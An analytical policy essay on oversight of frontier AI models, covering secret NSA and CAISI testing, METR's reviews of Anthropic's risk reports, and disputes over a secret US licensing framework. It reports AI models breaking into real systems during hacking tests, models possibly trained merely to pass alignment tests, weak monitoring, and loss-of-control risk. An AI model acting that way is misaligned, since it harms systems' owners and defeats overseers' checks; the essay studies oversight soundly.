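Officials have rarely defended secret testing at length in public, but the policy writer Anton Leicht, who is wary of it, explains their reasoning fairly in *Locked Down*. He imagines officials asking whether someone could jailbreak, copy or steal a model. The company can only say what is likely, for example that there will be few jailbreaks, and that won't satisfy an official whose job is to prevent attacks. The NSA can also use secret knowledge of real networks and adversaries, and it has the mathematicians to check a discovery about encryption.

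Leicht worries that once the important information is classified, the agencies can defend the secrecy by arguing that only they understand the problem, and nobody without a security clearance will be able to contradict them. Leicht also expects the agencies to gain power more by delaying releases than by refusing them outright, because an agency that sees every model first can hold up a release by testing slowly.

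Congressional intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general provide some oversight of secret work. They can check whether the agency followed its own rules, but few of them could tell if a hacking test gave the model too small a token budget.

### Assessors outside the agencies

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. As a compromise, Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final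 decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

An extra assessor would take time, and 30 days is already short. Liu replies that the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is a good answer to the concern about delay, but the contracts raise doubts about the centers' independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center checking the NSA's work would be criticising part of its own sponsor. The center would probably correct a technical error, but it might hesitate to say that the NSA was using its tests to slow a company down.

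Private evaluators don't have that sponsor. Leicht hopes they can become better at testing than the NSA, which would weaken the claim that only intelligence agencies can do the job. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR has only the access that Anthropic grants and could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself, and adds that METR has too few people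 for the job.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a good test of these objections. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the public report to change to match it.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because its sample was small, its questions were broad, and people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

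The next review, in October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developer's wishes in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

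METR had much more direct access to the evidence that autumn, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for just over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

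Even with inside access, METR could only roughly estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that, on tasks with clear goals, the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

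The team could, however, compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its best estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the figure was to two.

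That mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at roughly a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so the announcement does not show that METR was right about the July models.

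Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the problem worse. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

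Outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to discover, by accident, an incident it had missed. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and had found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a subsequent search of about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

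Those numbers support Gyges's point about staffing. A team the size of METR's that did nothing but read one transcript a minute for eleven weeks would get through about 66,000 of the 9.2 million, or 0.7%. An evaluator of that size has to rely on the company's own searches, on automated tools or on samples.

METR is hard to dismiss as a friend of the company because it published criticism and disclosed the redactions. But it could not force Anthropic to produce evidence, and it could not publish everything it saw or stop a release. METR did similar work in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the four companies withheld information important to its conclusions. But all four had agreed to take part, so the pilot does not show how METR would fare with an unwilling company.

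### A legal gate with published criteria

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic said it would accept the government having the power to stop unsafe releases if a law set out the process. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

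Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, judged the draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He was not sure that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet knows what some of the criteria should be. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, a developer could soon pass them with a dangerous model.

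A law could avoid much of this by specifying the procedure and leaving the tests to experts. It could name who decides, set a deadline, require written reasons and allow an appeal. Testing for hacking is further advanced than testing for loss of control. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the government benchmark in the June order is what a workable mandatory system would need. But that benchmark is secret, so Congress would have to decide how much of it a developer could see before being judged by it.

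### Whether the US framework is already a licence

Some critics think the United States already requires government approval for new AI models, even without a law behind the requirement. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 26, 2026), Dean Ball called the arrangement "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing the removal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. Ball considered it a major problem that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

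Ball knew the administration's policy well, having helped write its AI Action Plan. According to the AI education company SmarterX, Ball was also about to join OpenAI, one of the affected companies, but stressed that the essay gave personal views.

Conner reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics, arguing that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, every other developer learned what might happen to a company that displeased officials. Conner warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model and refuse it to the other, though nothing suggests that this has happened. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

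Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer planning a release would need answers to all of these questions.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the policy analyst Bharath Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. The benchmark is secret, so a company must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially useful. A company could still decline and bet that the government will do nothing, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

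The White House denies all of this. Its fact sheet on the June order said the order created no mandatory licensing (The Blaze, 2026), and an official said in July that OpenAI had not needed permission to release GPT-5.6. An Axios source quoted in Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* also denied that the administration was taking a stricter approach to that model, and said officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

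A legal analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, supports the denial. It concluded that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But courts can help only a company that refuses and is willing to sue. If officials ask for a delay by phone and the company agrees, there may be no decision for a judge to review.

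The June order does not impose a licence requirement, but Commerce's letter to Anthropic did, under export control law. Commerce withdrew the letter with conditions. According to the law firm Steptoe, one was that Anthropic would coordinate future launches with the government. For Anthropic, at least, the system works much like licensing, but without the published standards and right of appeal that a licence applicant would normally expect.

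OpenAI objects to limited previews as a lasting default, but it is less hostile to government testing than that objection might suggest. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the company was also working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI may therefore dislike case-by-case approval and still want clear rules for early testing.

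### What the government has kept from the public

On June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

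CAISI could continue testing and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which doesn't explain why CAISI should stop publishing.

The pause can't have been complete, because CAISI later published its findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It has published no similar report on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Foreign developers could reasonably suspect that the US government publicizes weaknesses in their products while protecting American ones, even if the real reason is that American companies share their models in confidence.

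Keeping the August framework secret is harder to justify. The benchmark and threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A select group of companies has seen it. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

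In early September, the nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework and learn the legal authority behind it. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exceptions. The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages but had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved.

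The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The law protects classified information, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. Agencies generally find it hard to use the exception for deliberations to withhold a final policy they are already applying, so the courts may still make the government release at least part of the framework.

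### What publication would give away

A full report on a hacking test could help attackers. It might contain a working jailbreak, an unpatched flaw, or test tasks that reveal what the NSA knows. A foreign intelligence service could use even a bare score to work out which unreleased model is most worth stealing. That last risk shrinks once the model launches and attackers can try it themselves. Developers also publish much of this kind of information. For example, Anthropic's system card gave the rate at which Mythos 5 turned browser flaws into working attacks.

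When results are secret, defenders may not learn that they need to act, and allied governments without early access lose one of their few sources of information. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Fable 5 dispute, outside experts would have learned much more from a CAISI comparison with weaker models than from Anthropic's two-word account of the verdict. This problem is more serious because, as Cotra notes, the methods are unsettled. When experts don't agree on how to measure a risk, readers need the evidence as well as the conclusion.

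Secret rules can also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes smaller developers as working without knowing the rules, while the biggest labs have seen them. The harm may be limited for now, because the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models and less advanced systems. But a company that hopes to reach the frontier next year already has to plan its security and release dates.

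In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security, but ask it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Liu similarly wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

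A reasonable division might look like this:

| Material | Main risk of publishing it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Classified test tasks and attack methods | Attackers learn from them, and developers train models on them | Not while the tests are in use |
| Jailbreaks and software flaws | Attackers use them before anyone makes a repair | After the repair, with the developer told at once |
| The exact cyber threshold | Developers adjust a model to score just below it | Perhaps never, but tell affected developers in confidence |
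| Overall scores and the strength of safeguards | Thieves learn which unreleased model to target | On the day of release |
| Deadlines, reviewers' duties, partner criteria and appeals | Very little | Now |

The fourth row is the hardest to apply. If a model's safeguards are weak at launch, publishing the test result may encourage attacks, but withholding it protects a product that perhaps should not be on sale. An agency could give the developer a short deadline to fix the safeguards, then publish the result whether or not the developer meets it.

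Agencies could also copy METR's practice of disclosing whether the missing material affected its conclusions. CAISI might state in a summary that a model's safeguards were adequate, that the main evidence was classified, and that the unclassified tests alone would have been inconclusive. Readers still couldn't check the classified evidence, but they would know how much the conclusion depended on it.

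### Evidence that could settle parts of the dispute

Supporters of the NSA and of CAISI disagree about how much classified knowledge improves a test. To find out, the two agencies could examine the same model separately, with the same time and computing budget, and let an outside panel with security clearances compare their findings. If classified knowledge led the NSA to serious dangers that CAISI missed, the NSA's leading role would be easier to defend. If most of the NSA's extra findings came from better software or more staff, the government could give CAISI those resources.

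An agency could also measure how dangerous a report would be before publishing it. It could ask two equally skilled teams to attack a model in a closed environment, and give only one of them the draft public report. A report that cut the time to a working attack from two days to two hours should stay secret, but the case for withholding it would be weak if it made little difference. This test would be far better than guessing, though it would miss some harms, such as helping a thief choose a target.

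The main question about private evaluators is whether the evidence they can't publish supports their conclusions. A second evaluator or a government team with no ties to Anthropic could read METR's redacted material and write its own conclusion before seeing METR's. Even if the two agreed, Anthropic might not have shown them everything, so the second team would also need the right to choose some of the records it reviews.

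Settling the licensing dispute requires knowing what happens when a company refuses a request from officials. The administration could publish, without naming models, how often it has asked for a delay or a limited release, how often a developer refused, and what officials did next. One case in which a developer released a covered model against officials' wishes and suffered no penalty would support the White House's position better than any number of cases in which companies agreed.
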